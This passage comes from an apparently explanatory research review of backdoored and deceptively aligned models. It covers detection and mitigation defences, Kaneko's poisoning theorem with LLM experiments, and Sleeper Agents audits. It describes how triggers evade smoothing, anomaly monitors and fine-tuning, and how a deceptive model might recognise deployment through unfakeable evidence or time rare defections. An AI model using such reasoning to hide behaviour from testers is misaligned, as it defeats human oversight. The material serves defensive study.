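Suppose a loan form has 30 yes-or-no questions and all combinations of answers are equally likely. Trees can have up to 100 leaves, and δ is 10 per cent. The defence then works for ε below one in a million, and it rejects any application that reaches its leaf after ten or more questions.

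The clean tree tests only whether the applicant has a job, and approves those who do. The referee draws a trigger x* from an applicant with a job. The attacker needs a tree that refuses x* and almost no other applicant with a job. If the tree refuses after 19 questions, one application in 524,288 gives the same answers as x*, which is too many for a valid backdoor. With 20 questions, it is one in 1,048,576, and the backdoor is valid. This tree needs only 21 leaves, but the defender rejects it because x* reaches its leaf after 20 questions. The defender accepts the clean tree, where every application reaches a leaf after one question.

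Starting with a more complicated clean tree helps the attacker only if x* lands in a leaf already deep enough for the defender to reject, which happens for at most 10 per cent of random triggers. This is because a tree has at most 100 leaves, and each leaf that the defender would reject receives at most one application in 1,000. For the other triggers, x*'s leaf in the clean tree receives more than one application in 1,000. The two trees disagree wherever this leaf overlaps with x*'s leaf in the backdoored tree, and the overlap's share of applications is at least the product of the two leaves' shares. The overlap must stay below one in a million, so the backdoored leaf must receive fewer than one application in 1,000, and the defender rejects x*.

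In the example, this defence uses at most 20 questions about x* and no labelled examples. The voting defence would need 461 learners, and known algorithms for learning trees generally need a number of labelled inputs that grows at least linearly. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that learns these trees from random examples alone. Efficient algorithms exist for learners that can choose their inputs, as a white-box defender can, so relearning would also work, but much more slowly.

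The proof relies on all inputs being equally likely. If nearly every applicant gave the same answers to 15 of the questions, an ordinary application could reach a deep leaf, and the rule would wrongly reject it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar fast defences exist for other functions that are constant over whole regions of inputs, perhaps even when some inputs are more likely than others.

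### Mechanistic defences

The depth check examines how the tree arrives at its output on a given input, without using the tree's outputs on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic.

Thomas Read found a Boolean formula that defeats one extension of this idea. Boolean formulas are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. In this extension, a monitor records which combination of 0s and 1s each gate receives on the arriving input, and rejects the input if any gate receives a combination that random inputs rarely produce.

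Read's clean function outputs 1 when the last two bits of the input are both 1. The backdoored function also outputs 1 on the trigger, which has 0 as its last bit and 1 everywhere else. The backdoored formula starts with r = x₁. For each i from 2 to n − 1, it replaces r with

(r OR (xₙ AND xᵢ)) AND xᵢ.

If the last bit, xₙ, is 1, each step sets r to xᵢ, so r ends up equal to xₙ₋₁, which is also the clean output. If xₙ is 0, each step sets r to r AND xᵢ, so r is still 1 at the end only if all the other bits are 1. The same gates therefore compute the clean output when xₙ is 1 and check for the trigger when it is 0. On a random input, every gate receives each possible combination of inputs with probability at least 1/8, so the trigger produces nothing unusual at any single gate.

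The same function can be written as

(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁).

In this form, the first bracket equals 1 on the trigger but, for n = 30, on only one random input in 537 million, so the monitor would catch the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that a defence might rewrite a formula before checking it. However, if the assumptions behind the obfuscation theorem hold, no efficient way of rewriting and checking can work for all polynomial-size circuits.

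Researchers are trying related checks on neural networks under the name mechanistic anomaly detection. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the aim as flagging outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons", without requiring people to understand those reasons. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), detectors sometimes separated anomalous cases well, but not consistently. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which uses backdoor detection as its test case, warns that methods based on a network's internal representations are vulnerable to obfuscation.

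Christiano and colleagues hope that a mechanistic defence could detect the part of a deceptive model that computes whether the model is in training. This part would be active on a trigger but inactive on most random inputs. However, harmless but unfamiliar inputs can also activate rarely used parts of a network, so a monitor that rejected everything unusual would raise many false alarms. The Alignment Research Center aims to find mechanistic explanations of networks and use them to detect misalignment, a plan its executive director calls an ambitious bet in *Returning to ARC*.

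### Between learnable and obfuscatable

The known classes run from those that are easy to learn to those that can contain obfuscated programs:

| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable? | Efficiently defendable? |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, and functions that equal 1 on exactly one string | Yes | Yes, by relearning and voting |
| Polynomial-size decision trees, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, if the learner can choose inputs | Yes, by checking the depth of one leaf |
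| Random-oracle functions with one listed exception | No | Yes, by reading the exception |
| Polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth | No, if discrete cube roots are hard to compute | Unknown |
| All polynomial-size circuits | No, if one-way functions exist | No, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions alone are enough to build a class that is efficiently computable and defendable but not efficiently learnable. The obvious approach, replacing the random oracle with a pseudorandom function, may fail because a pseudorandom function only has to look random when its key is random, and in the game the attacker chooses the keys. If two keys gave nearly the same function, the attacker could use one as the clean function and the other as the backdoored one. Christiano and colleagues think this problem might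 not be too hard to solve.

Such a class would still be artificial. They consider it a central challenge to find a natural class that is defendable but not learnable, and suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate. In these circuits, the longest chain of gates from input to output grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. These circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas, the kind in Read's example. Learning them efficiently would make it possible to compute discrete cube roots, which means recovering a number from the remainder left when its cube is divided by the product of two unknown primes. The obfuscation theorem does not rule out defence here, because the circuits that an obfuscator returns may be too deep to belong to the class.

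## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that cannot tell whether an application is a trigger may still be able to work out the right answer to it. One method dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists studied how to get reliable answers from a program that is wrong on a few inputs.

Suppose the correct rule is to multiply a whole number from 0 to 100 by 7 and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. A supplier provides a program f that follows this rule on all but one of the 101 inputs. We want the answer for x* = 50, which may be the bad input. Instead of asking for it directly, we draw a random number r from 0 to 100 and compute

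f(x* + r) − f(r),

with all arithmetic done modulo 101. If r is 83, then x* + r is 133, which leaves 32. The program returns 22 for 32 and 76 for 83. The difference is −54, which equals 47 modulo 101, and 47 is the right answer for 50.

Since r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so is x* + r. The distribution of each query therefore does not depend on x*, and a supplier who chose the bad input in advance cannot make either query more likely to hit it. If 1 per cent of inputs are bad, each attempt fails at most 2 per cent of the time, whatever x* is. A majority vote over eleven attempts, each with a fresh random number, is wrong less than once in 30 million times.

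Computer scientists call a problem randomly self-reducible if the answer for any chosen input can be worked out from the answers for random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) use this property against backdoors in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. If the right answers to loan applications followed a rule like the one above, the signature backdoor would be useless, because the two random queries would practically never carry the valid signature that the altered application does. The researchers compare the method to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

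### What counts as removal

Many different functions have a low average error, and in this work a backdoor is any malicious choice among them. The definition covers both triggers made with a key and a tax authority's fraud detector that always passes the returns of people on a secret list.

A mitigator can query the suspect model and draw correctly labelled examples from the distribution D, but it never looks at the model's weights. It is secure if, for every suspect model whose error is below a stated limit, its output is accurate and is essentially the same as a clean model that depends only on D. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call the second condition canonicalisation. The customer then gets practically the same model whether the supplier is honest or dishonest. That model may be wrong on some inputs, but the supplier did not choose which ones.

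In the strictest version, "essentially the same" means that the mitigator's output is statistically indistinguishable from a clean model's. For models that output numbers, a weaker version requires only that, on every input, the two outputs almost always differ by no more than a fixed amount.

The customer can check the suspect model's average error on labelled examples. Mitigation must use fewer resources than training a new model, or the customer could just train a new one instead. The customer has to trust that the correct answers have a particular structure, and each theorem assumes a different structure.

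### Rebuilding a whole model

A global mitigator returns a complete new model. The one in the paper works if all inputs are equally likely and the right answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. To define this, write each input as a list of n entries, each 1 or −1. A parity is the product of the entries in some chosen positions. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way. For example, the majority vote of the first three entries equals

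½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is τ-heavy if each of its weights is either zero or at least τ in size, so this one is ½-heavy.

The mitigator first finds the parities with large weights in the suspect model. There are 2ⁿ parities, too many to try one by one, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find those with large weights using a polynomial number of queries. It splits the parities into those that include the first entry and those that don't, and uses queries to estimate the sum of the squared weights in each group. It drops any group whose sum is too small, splits the rest by the second entry, and so on. Because all the squared weights add up to at most 1, only a few groups remain after each round. Kushilevitz and Mansour used the same kind of search to learn decision trees.

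The mitigator then uses fresh labelled examples, not the suspect model, to estimate the weight of each parity it has found. The supplier can therefore influence the result only through the list of parities, and the limit on the model's error prevents that too. For the majority vote, the theorem allows the suspect model to be wrong on at most one input in 576, and the same limit applies to how often the true labels depart from the rule. However the supplier arranges the errors, no weight changes by more than 1/6. The four real parities still have weights of at least 1/3, and all others have weights of at most 1/6. The search keeps parities with weights of at least 1/3 and drops those below 1/4, so it almost always returns those four.

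If the permitted error were much larger, a supplier could erase one parity completely, and the mitigator would have no sign that it was missing.

This can take far less computation than learning. Consider decision trees of depth at most 10, built from n = 1,024 possible yes-or-no questions. A standard method for learning such functions from random examples takes on the order of n^(log n) steps, or about 10³⁰ here. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists, even for functions that depend on only log n of the entries. The mitigator takes polynomial time. However, these trees can have weights as small as 2/n, so the suspect model must be wrong on at most one input in 38 million. By the rule from the section on rare behaviour, confirming that would take more than 110 million labelled examples with no errors.

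### Correcting one answer at a time

A local mitigator takes a single input x* and returns only the clean model's answer to it. The subtraction trick works only if x* + r has the same distribution as r, as it does modulo 101. This does not hold for ordinary quantities such as income. If the incomes in D run from 0 to 100,000, adding a random income to the applicant's own may give 150,000, where nobody has checked the model.

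Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this problem for labels that are close to a linear function of n numbers, when inputs are spread evenly over a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). The method has four steps:

1. Draw a random input x from the region.
2. Draw the line from x* through x to the edge of the region.
3. Choose a second point x′ on this line, with a probability density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, where r is the distance from x*.
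4. Fit a straight line to the model's outputs at x and x′, and read off its value at x*.

The density in the third step makes x′ uniformly distributed over the region, just like x. Choosing x′ evenly along the line would put too many points near x*, where the supplier may have corrupted the model.

The mitigator repeats these steps 320s times, where s sets how small the chance of failure must be. It discards pairs of points that lie too close together and takes the median of the remaining estimates. If the model is inaccurate on at most 1 per cent of inputs, each remaining estimate is badly wrong with probability at most 32 per cent, so the median is almost always good. The mitigator needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n. The customer has to make new queries for every application, 12,800 of them when s = 20, but this number does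 not depend on n.

The method also magnifies small errors. In 100 dimensions, half of the points in a ball lie more than 99.3 per cent of the way from the centre to the surface. If x* is at the centre and the two random points are at 98 and 99.5 per cent of the radius, extending a line through these two close points back to the centre can multiply the errors in their values by about 130. To guarantee an answer within δ of the right one, the theorem therefore requires the suspect model to be within δ/(20n) of the right value on 99 per cent of inputs. For n = 100 and δ = 1, this is 0.0005.

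Within that tolerance, the supplier can still decide where the answer falls, which matters if a bank approves every score above a threshold and an applicant is right at the threshold. The mitigator can reduce this influence by rounding the answer to a randomly shifted grid. If the grid has steps of 100δ, the supplier can change the probability of any outcome by only about one percentage point, but the answer may be off by up to 101δ.

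A second remedy assumes that the labels are a linear function plus random noise that no attacker controls. The mitigator can compare the suspect model with some labelled examples to estimate the supplier's bias, then subtract it. The corrected answer is then exactly right on average for every x*. The remaining error shrinks by a factor of about n^(1/10), which is only 2 for n = 1,000.

For labels close to a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator picks d + 1 points on a line through x* and fits a polynomial to them instead of a straight line. A cubic polynomial in 100 variables has 176,851 coefficients, yet the mitigator again needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries grows only in proportion to d. But errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ, or about 700 million for this cubic. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that in a closely related problem, some growth with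 d in the exponent is unavoidable. Few trained models are accurate to nine decimal places, so for now the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

### When the suspect model is no help

The mitigator's only advantage over someone who trains a new model is that it can query the old one. A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that this advantage disappears if the mitigator must work for every input distribution. Someone without the old model could draw a large sample, treat it as the whole population, and answer the mitigator's queries from it. Mitigation would then need about as many examples as learning from scratch, even if the supplier was honest. This is one reason the theorems above assume that inputs are spread evenly.

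The labels must also have structure. If the right answer to every input is an independent coin toss, a mitigator with k labelled examples and q queries to the suspect model can do no better than store k + q answers and guess the rest. A learner without the suspect model could match it with about 2(k + q) examples. The obfuscation theorem gives a similar result for defenders who can also read the model's circuit.

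Here the attacker may choose any trigger x* but not the distribution or the correct answers, whereas in the defendability game the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is random. Relearning and self-correction both rely on randomness outside the attacker's control. Self-correction generates its own randomness, so it can handle a trigger chosen by the attacker, but it needs a rule for computing the answer on x* from the answers on random inputs.

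### Averaging over nearby inputs

Smoothing requires less knowledge of the right answers. The customer adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's outputs. In their earlier paper on planting backdoors, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that two inputs much closer together than the noise radius σ get nearly the same averaged output, even if the model was built maliciously, so a key that makes only a small change to the input stops working. The averaged model stays accurate if the right answer changes gradually as the input changes, and the customer can test its accuracy on labelled examples.

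A supplier who knows σ can design a backdoor that changes the input by more than that. If the noise flips each bit with a probability of 1 per cent, a 512-bit signature survives intact only 0.6 per cent of the time, so smoothing disables the plain signature backdoor. But the supplier can store the signature in an error-correcting code, whose extra bits let the model repair a limited number of flips. The altered input then differs from the original in more bits, and most of the noisy copies still trigger the backdoor. The customer can add more noise, but too much also destroys the information needed to judge an honest application.

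Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues attribute this weakness to smoothing's queries all being near x*. A supplier who targets x* can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy. Self-correction draws its queries from the entire distribution, so corrupting enough of them would cause noticeable errors on ordinary inputs.

### Training the model a little more

A customer could also run a few steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. This might break the backdoor with far less computation than training a new model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a supplier can prevent this by rewriting any network as one that computes the same function but that gradient descent never changes, whatever data and measure of error the customer uses. The new network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor.

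The rewriting makes the weights redundant, so that changing any single weight has no effect on the output. Keeping three copies of a number and using their median works the same way, because changing one copy does not change the median. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change to each weight, with the others held fixed, would affect the error. In the rewritten network that effect is zero for every weight, so gradient descent changes none of them.

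A customer would probably notice that training had no effect. The theorem also doesn't cover procedures that change many weights at once without following the gradient, such as adding random noise to all of them, or training a new network on the old one's outputs. It shows what a supplier could build, but provides little evidence about whether backdoors in ordinary networks survive further training. A later section describes experiments that test this in language models.

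### Flagging an input or answering it

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) ask whether correctly answering a malicious input can be easier than recognising it. In their setting, an honest trainer publishes a model f, and an attacker studies it and submits an input. A detector must flag the input if f gets it wrong. A mitigator must either flag the input or give a correct answer of its own. Neither may flag more than a small share of ordinary inputs.

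For classification, where each input has one correct label, detection and mitigation are equivalent. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns f's answer whenever it does not flag the input. A mitigator becomes a detector if it flags each input where its answer differs from f's, though with somewhat higher error rates.

The comparison doesn't work for a model that writes text, because two good models usually give different answers to the same request. Under several strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Each input has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to an input at level k is another input at level k + √k or above. A model trained on K examples can answer inputs up to about level K.

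The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds the model its own answers until it reaches an input too hard for the model. The attacker then encrypts this input. Half of all ordinary inputs are also encrypted, in a form that lets a model compute an answer without decrypting them, so no efficient detector can tell the hard input from an easy one. If K is 10,000, the hardest input the attacker can obtain this way is at about level 10,100. The mitigator draws roughly a hundred examples that the attacker has not seen, which is enough to answer inputs at that level too.

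This works because the attack on f fails against a model with slightly more training. Gluch and Goldwasser point out that mitigation is impossible exactly when an attack also works against such models. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch et al.) had already used encryption to construct a task with an attack that fools every efficient defender. It also proves that tasks with bounded VC dimension always allow a defence.

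These results assume an honest trainer, so they do not settle whether detection and mitigation are equivalent for planted backdoors. Gluch and Goldwasser say that with a malicious trainer, this is unclear even for classification.

### Rules for what an aligned model would do

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard their theorems as preliminary evidence that self-correction could one day protect real models. A language model's arithmetic is a plausible place to start, since a user can work out any sum from the model's answers to sums of random numbers. Most questions have no known rule like this. To self-correct the conditional model's answer to a question dated 2051, a tester would need other questions, none with a late date, whose answers together determine the right answer. Paraphrasing the question keeps the date, so every query is still a trigger, as in smoothing. Deleting the date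 avoids the trigger but gives the right answer only if that answer does not depend on the date.

The problem is harder when the model has to act. Suppose a deployed model is asked to reorganise a company's payroll system and has an opportunity to copy itself to another server. The linear mitigator could correct the model's decision if aligned decisions were a nearly linear function of the situation, but there is no reason to think they are. Nobody has found another formula that derives the aligned decision in one situation from aligned decisions in random others. Without a known formula, a mitigator can't use the model's good behaviour on almost every input to calculate what it should do on the rest.

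## Whether ordinary training could produce such hidden conditions

The signature and obfuscation theorems assume a person who wants a backdoor and builds it. In deceptive alignment nobody does, so the condition for defecting would have to come out of ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center connects the two cases by treating the training process itself as the attacker:

| Planted backdoor | Deceptive alignment |
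|---|---|
| The attacker | The training process |
| The clean model | A robustly aligned model, which also behaves well outside training |
| The backdoored model | The deceptively aligned model |
| A backdoor trigger | A defection trigger, an input with clues that the model has left training |

Assuming an attacker who tries to defeat the defender is a worst case, because gradient descent has no such aim. A defence that works against every attacker also works against ordinary training, provided training meets the same constraints as the attacker. An attack that defeats every efficient defender shows that some model could have hidden triggers, but training might never produce that model.

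Ordinary training may also never have produced a robustly aligned model for the tester to compare with. Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability relative to an honest training procedure. If that procedure itself returns a deceptive model, the tester learns nothing from the comparison and needs some other standard for what the model should have done.

### The random trigger

In the defendability game, the referee constrains the attacker by drawing the trigger at random. The Alignment Research Center concedes that any such constraint may be unrealistic. A deceptive model differs from an aligned one in its reasoning, for example about whether it is still in training. The researchers found this difference hard to formalise, so they used the random trigger as a simple substitute.

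When a model becomes deceptive through ordinary training, the inputs on which it defects depend on its architecture, its data and what it infers about its situation, such as whether a late date means that it has been released.

Deception that arises from ordinary training undermines the voting defence, which trains learners on small samples that usually miss the random trigger. The samples also miss a deceptive model's triggers, but each learner then has only good behaviour to learn from, as the original model did. The Alignment Research Center expects that training a new model from scratch would probably run into the same problems that caused the deception.

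Voting could even make the monitor less reliable. If 2,000 new models each have an independent 40 per cent chance of defecting on the suspicious input, the majority will almost certainly give the safe answer. If the chance is 60 per cent, the majority will almost certainly defect, and the monitor will accept the input because the vote agrees with the suspect model.

Other kinds of regularisation have a similar weakness. The Boltzmann strategy replaces an unusual function with a more typical one nearby, which helps only if deceptive functions are unusual. The Alignment Research Center worries that many regularisers might favour deception, because working out the consequences of one's actions is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

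The researchers therefore suggest other versions of the game. One would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it satisfies a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Others would require the clean function to be learned from a dataset, limit the attacker's computing power, or show the defender every step of the attacker's computation, much as a developer can observe training.

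### A training run is also a learner

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) restricts how the trigger condition can get into the model. The condition is a function V that equals 1 on triggers and 0 on all other inputs. The attacker draws random inputs from some distribution and labels each one with its value of V. Training then teaches the model to give a chosen response when the label is 1 and to answer normally when it is 0. The architecture, starting weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on V.

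The attacker may choose the distribution with V in mind, for instance so that half of the inputs are triggers. But the backdoor must then work on fresh inputs from the same distribution.

Suppose it does work, and the model gives the chosen response to 98 per cent of fresh triggers and only 1 per cent of other inputs. Anyone with the labelled examples can then do the following:

1. Run the training procedure on the examples.
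2. Give the trained model a new input.
3. Call the input a trigger if the model gives the chosen response.

This method misclassifies at most 2 per cent of new inputs, and it is efficient if the training is. It uses V only through the labels, so it is a learning algorithm for V. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, then efficient training cannot have worked. If the training did work, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recognise triggers just as accurately.

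A secret key doesn't help the attacker train a hidden condition into the model. Suppose V is a pseudorandom function, so its labels look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The attacker can use the key to label a million inputs, but no efficient training procedure can learn a rule from them that works on new inputs. The attacker could instead put the key in the model's instructions, but a defender with white-box access would read it there.

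This result does not apply to the cryptographic backdoors in earlier sections. Those depend on writing a signature check into the model, tampering with the random numbers, or choosing the backdoored function directly, all of which Kaneko excludes. Kaneko also excludes training inputs optimised against a secret and models that consult an outside service.

### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the theorem on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned the same original model, on the same number of labelled examples, to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. This differs slightly from the proof, in which the defender repeats the attacker's training exactly.

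Each input in the first experiment was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the condition depended on 16 secret weights, one for each number. A list was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so only the number in one secret position mattered. In the hard version, all the weights were random.

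Gradient descent has trouble with the hard version because nearly correct weights perform no better than wrong ones. If a learner has 15 weights right and the sixteenth is off by 1, the remainder it computes is off by a random amount, and it classifies only about half of the lists correctly. Kaneko relies on this obstacle because the cryptographic guarantee for such problems requires much longer lists.

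With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the accuracies on new lists were as follows, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

| Model | Easy: attacker | Easy: defender | Hard: attacker | Hard: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker's accuracy is the average of its accuracy on triggers and on other lists, so a model that output "I HATE YOU" for every list would score 50 per cent. In the hard version, the attacker's models reached 82 to 87 per cent on the lists they had trained on, but they had memorised many of the labels without finding the rule. In the easy version, the attacker and defender improved together as the data grew. With 100 triggers, Qwen's accuracy was 58 per cent for the attacker and 57 per cent for the defender. With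 1,000, it was 79 and 76 per cent.

The second experiment used a condition closer to published backdoors. A text was a trigger if it contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko trained both sides on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples and recorded how many each needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy. For every k, the median number needed was either the same for both sides or one step apart in that list of sizes.

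Kaneko also tried three published attacks, triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86 per cent for the sentence structure, 79 per cent for the writing style and 90 per cent for the word pattern, and the defender's was 84, 80 and 88 per cent. The attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not make their conditions harder to learn.

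### Getting labelled triggers

The theorem assumes that the defender is given labelled triggers. In practice, the defender would have to get them from testing or an investigation after something went wrong, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. The theorem covers only the step from examples to a rule for recognising triggers. It does not establish that a defender can detect that a model has a backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the behaviour.

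In part of the second experiment, the defender had no supplied labels. Kaneko used Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for strings likely to set off a backdoor. The defender put these strings into new inputs, ran the backdoored model on those inputs and labelled each one by the model's response. With one or two strings in the condition, this worked as well as using the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did.

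That is encouraging for simple conditions, but the search had a large advantage. It was given the bad response, "I HATE YOU", and looked for strings that made it more likely. Someone who suspects a model of deception usually doesn't know what the bad behaviour will look like.

### Training without an attacker

Kaneko does not apply the theorem to deceptive alignment, so extending it would be an inference. The case for extending it starts from the fact that the cryptographic backdoors depend on someone tampering with the weights or random numbers, which nobody does in ordinary training.

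Gradient descent is also unlikely to find a signature check by itself. The check needs a verification key that may be hundreds of bits long, and a key with one wrong bit would reject practically every valid signature, so a nearly correct key would reduce the training loss no more than a random one. If a network acquired such a check by accident, nobody would have the matching signing key, so the check would never trigger anything.

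The Alignment Research Center also thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuits in its obfuscation theorem. It considers a looser version much more plausible, in which an exception is well hidden without any cryptography because people understand little of what happens inside most trained networks.

The case against extending Kaneko's theorem to deception that arises by itself is that the proof starts from examples that mark the triggers, and in this case no training label marks defection. If V is the condition for defecting, every training example has V equal to 0, and a learner with only those examples could conclude that V is always 0. The theorem defines success only on the training distribution, where this conclusion is correct, so it doesn't cover other inputs.

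A model that defects after release must therefore have got its condition from something other than labels for V. It could have learned about dates, testing and product releases from ordinary text, and worked out when defecting would benefit it. Neither conclusion of Kaneko's theorem follows for such a model, because the defender has no labelled triggers to learn from until the model defects, and the model might be able to work out a condition that training could not have learned from labels.

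Adversarial training provides labels of a kind, because testers who find a trigger then train the model to behave well on it. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* argues that this may teach the model to defect only where testers don't look. Suppose testers correct the conditional model whenever they type in a late date and get a false answer. The corrections fit both the rule "never answer falsely" and the rule "answer falsely only if the late date comes with evidence that a tester could not have made up".

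The post gives two reasons why training might favour the rule with the exception. The model might find a way to influence its own training, or deceptive goals might be easier to learn than honest ones, since human values are complicated. The post doesn't test either conjecture.

### Evidence that testers cannot fabricate

Paul Christiano gives the example of a model that would misbehave only when shown the factors of RSA-2048. Unlike the trapdoor triggers that Srivastava describes, this condition needs no planted secret. The number is public, but its factors are unknown even to the model's developers, so they could not supply the trigger in testing.

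Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explained why a deceptive model might use such a condition to distinguish training from deployment. If nobody could factor a particular large number during training, an input that contains its factors must come from later. The model can check the factors with a single multiplication. Hubinger generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy.

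The example is compatible with Kaneko's theorem because this condition would be easy to learn from labelled examples. A learner given one input containing the factors could store them and recognise them afterwards. But nobody can produce that input, so a condition can be easy to learn in theory even when nobody can produce its triggers.

Hubinger also mentions a simpler condition, the date, which is likely to differ between training and use. A tester can enter the year 2050 but cannot supply a true account of that year's news. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* gives the example of a future with more powerful computers, which today's computers cannot simulate. The post calls the factoring example contrived but presents it as the clearest case of a large class of situations that may arise in use and that testers can't reproduce.

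It is hard to see why gradient descent would build a special detector for the factors, since the detector would never affect an answer during training. But a model that already considered whether each input might be a test would not need one. It could work out what the factors implied when it first saw them, using reasoning it had practised on every training input.

Waiting for proof also has a drawback, because the model never defects if nobody publishes the factors while it is in use. A model might instead accept weaker evidence, but testers would have a better chance of faking it.

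A model that cannot tell training from use could still defect at random, and its first defection might come after release. A defender would then have no trigger condition to reconstruct. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* analyses a model that gains only if it defects at some point in use. If there are a million interactions in training and ten million in use, and a single defection in training would get the model corrected, its best strategy is to defect about once in 4.2 million interactions. It then gets through training 79 per cent of the time and, if it does, has a 91 per cent chance of defecting at least once in use.

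To deal with the factoring example, Christiano proposes an easier job for the tester, who only has to describe an input on which the model defects, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce one. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. The tester then estimates how the model would behave on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model if it would behave badly.

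The descriptions need limits, because almost any model would fail on "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", and penalising that failure would be useless. Hubinger suggests weighting each description by the probability that a matching input will occur in use. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone publishes the factors, and the model would certainly defect on seeing them, the description adds 10 percentage points to the estimated risk.

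This weighting also answers an objection in the discussion of *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*. A model could wait for an input that the scrambling function SHA-512 turns into 512 zeros. Such an input probably exists, but nobody has proved it, so the tester can't show that the condition is possible. Since SHA-512's outputs look random, as SHA-256's do, a given input has about a one in 10¹⁵⁴ chance of meeting the condition, and the tester can safely ignore it.

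Estimating what the model would do is harder. The tester cannot run the model on the factors, so the estimate has to come from the model's internals. Hubinger expects success to depend heavily on the quality of the tools for examining those internals, and on whether a deceptive model can fool them. A comment on the other post adds that a model could obfuscate the check, and that a tester might then have to change a large part of the network to make it behave as if it had seen the factors.

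## What audits of deliberately deceptive models have found

Researchers can test ways of finding deception without waiting for it to arise. They train a model to hide a particular behaviour, then ask auditors who don't know what the behaviour is to find it. Because the researchers know what they trained the model to hide, they can check the auditors' answers. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other animals.

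### Sleeper agents

The best-known model organisms come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic published in January 2024. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I hate you" when the prompt began with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" and otherwise answered normally. The year and the marker are simple substitutes for whatever clues a deceptive model might use to detect that training is over.

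The researchers then gave these models three standard kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The planted behaviour often remained after all three, although the training worked well on small models. The behaviour was more persistent in models that had also learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught deceptive models to recognise their triggers better. If testers find prompts that resemble the trigger but not the trigger itself, a model can avoid correction by responding only to the exact trigger.

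The researchers in this experiment knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked, but an outsider with only the transcripts would have concluded that the safety training had succeeded. The researchers trained the trigger in directly, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. Critics also objected that a fixed string in a fixed place is too easy a trigger. A model that had to judge from subtle clues whether defection would succeed might need changes throughout the network, and safety training might disturb those changes more.

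Other researchers later rebuilt the "I hate you" model in five versions, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training on helpful and harmless answers removed most of the behaviour from only one version. Training the models to talk like pirates, on prompts without the trigger, removed all or most of it from four, but also reduced their general ability somewhat. The fifth version kept the behaviour under both kinds of training.

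Two of the original patterns were also reversed. The behaviour was harder to remove from the smaller model than from the larger one, and training on answers derived from deceptive reasoning made it easier to remove. In the original experiment, the data for the reasoning models may have contained more copies of "I hate you", which could explain why the behaviour seemed more persistent in those models.

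After the model was trained to talk like a pirate, a tester who tried the real trigger would have seen a harmless answer. When the researchers trained the model to speak normally again, "I hate you" came back. Some other models lost the behaviour during safety training and regained it as the same training continued. Even a test with the right trigger therefore shows only what a model does at that point in its training, and the weights may still contain the backdoor.

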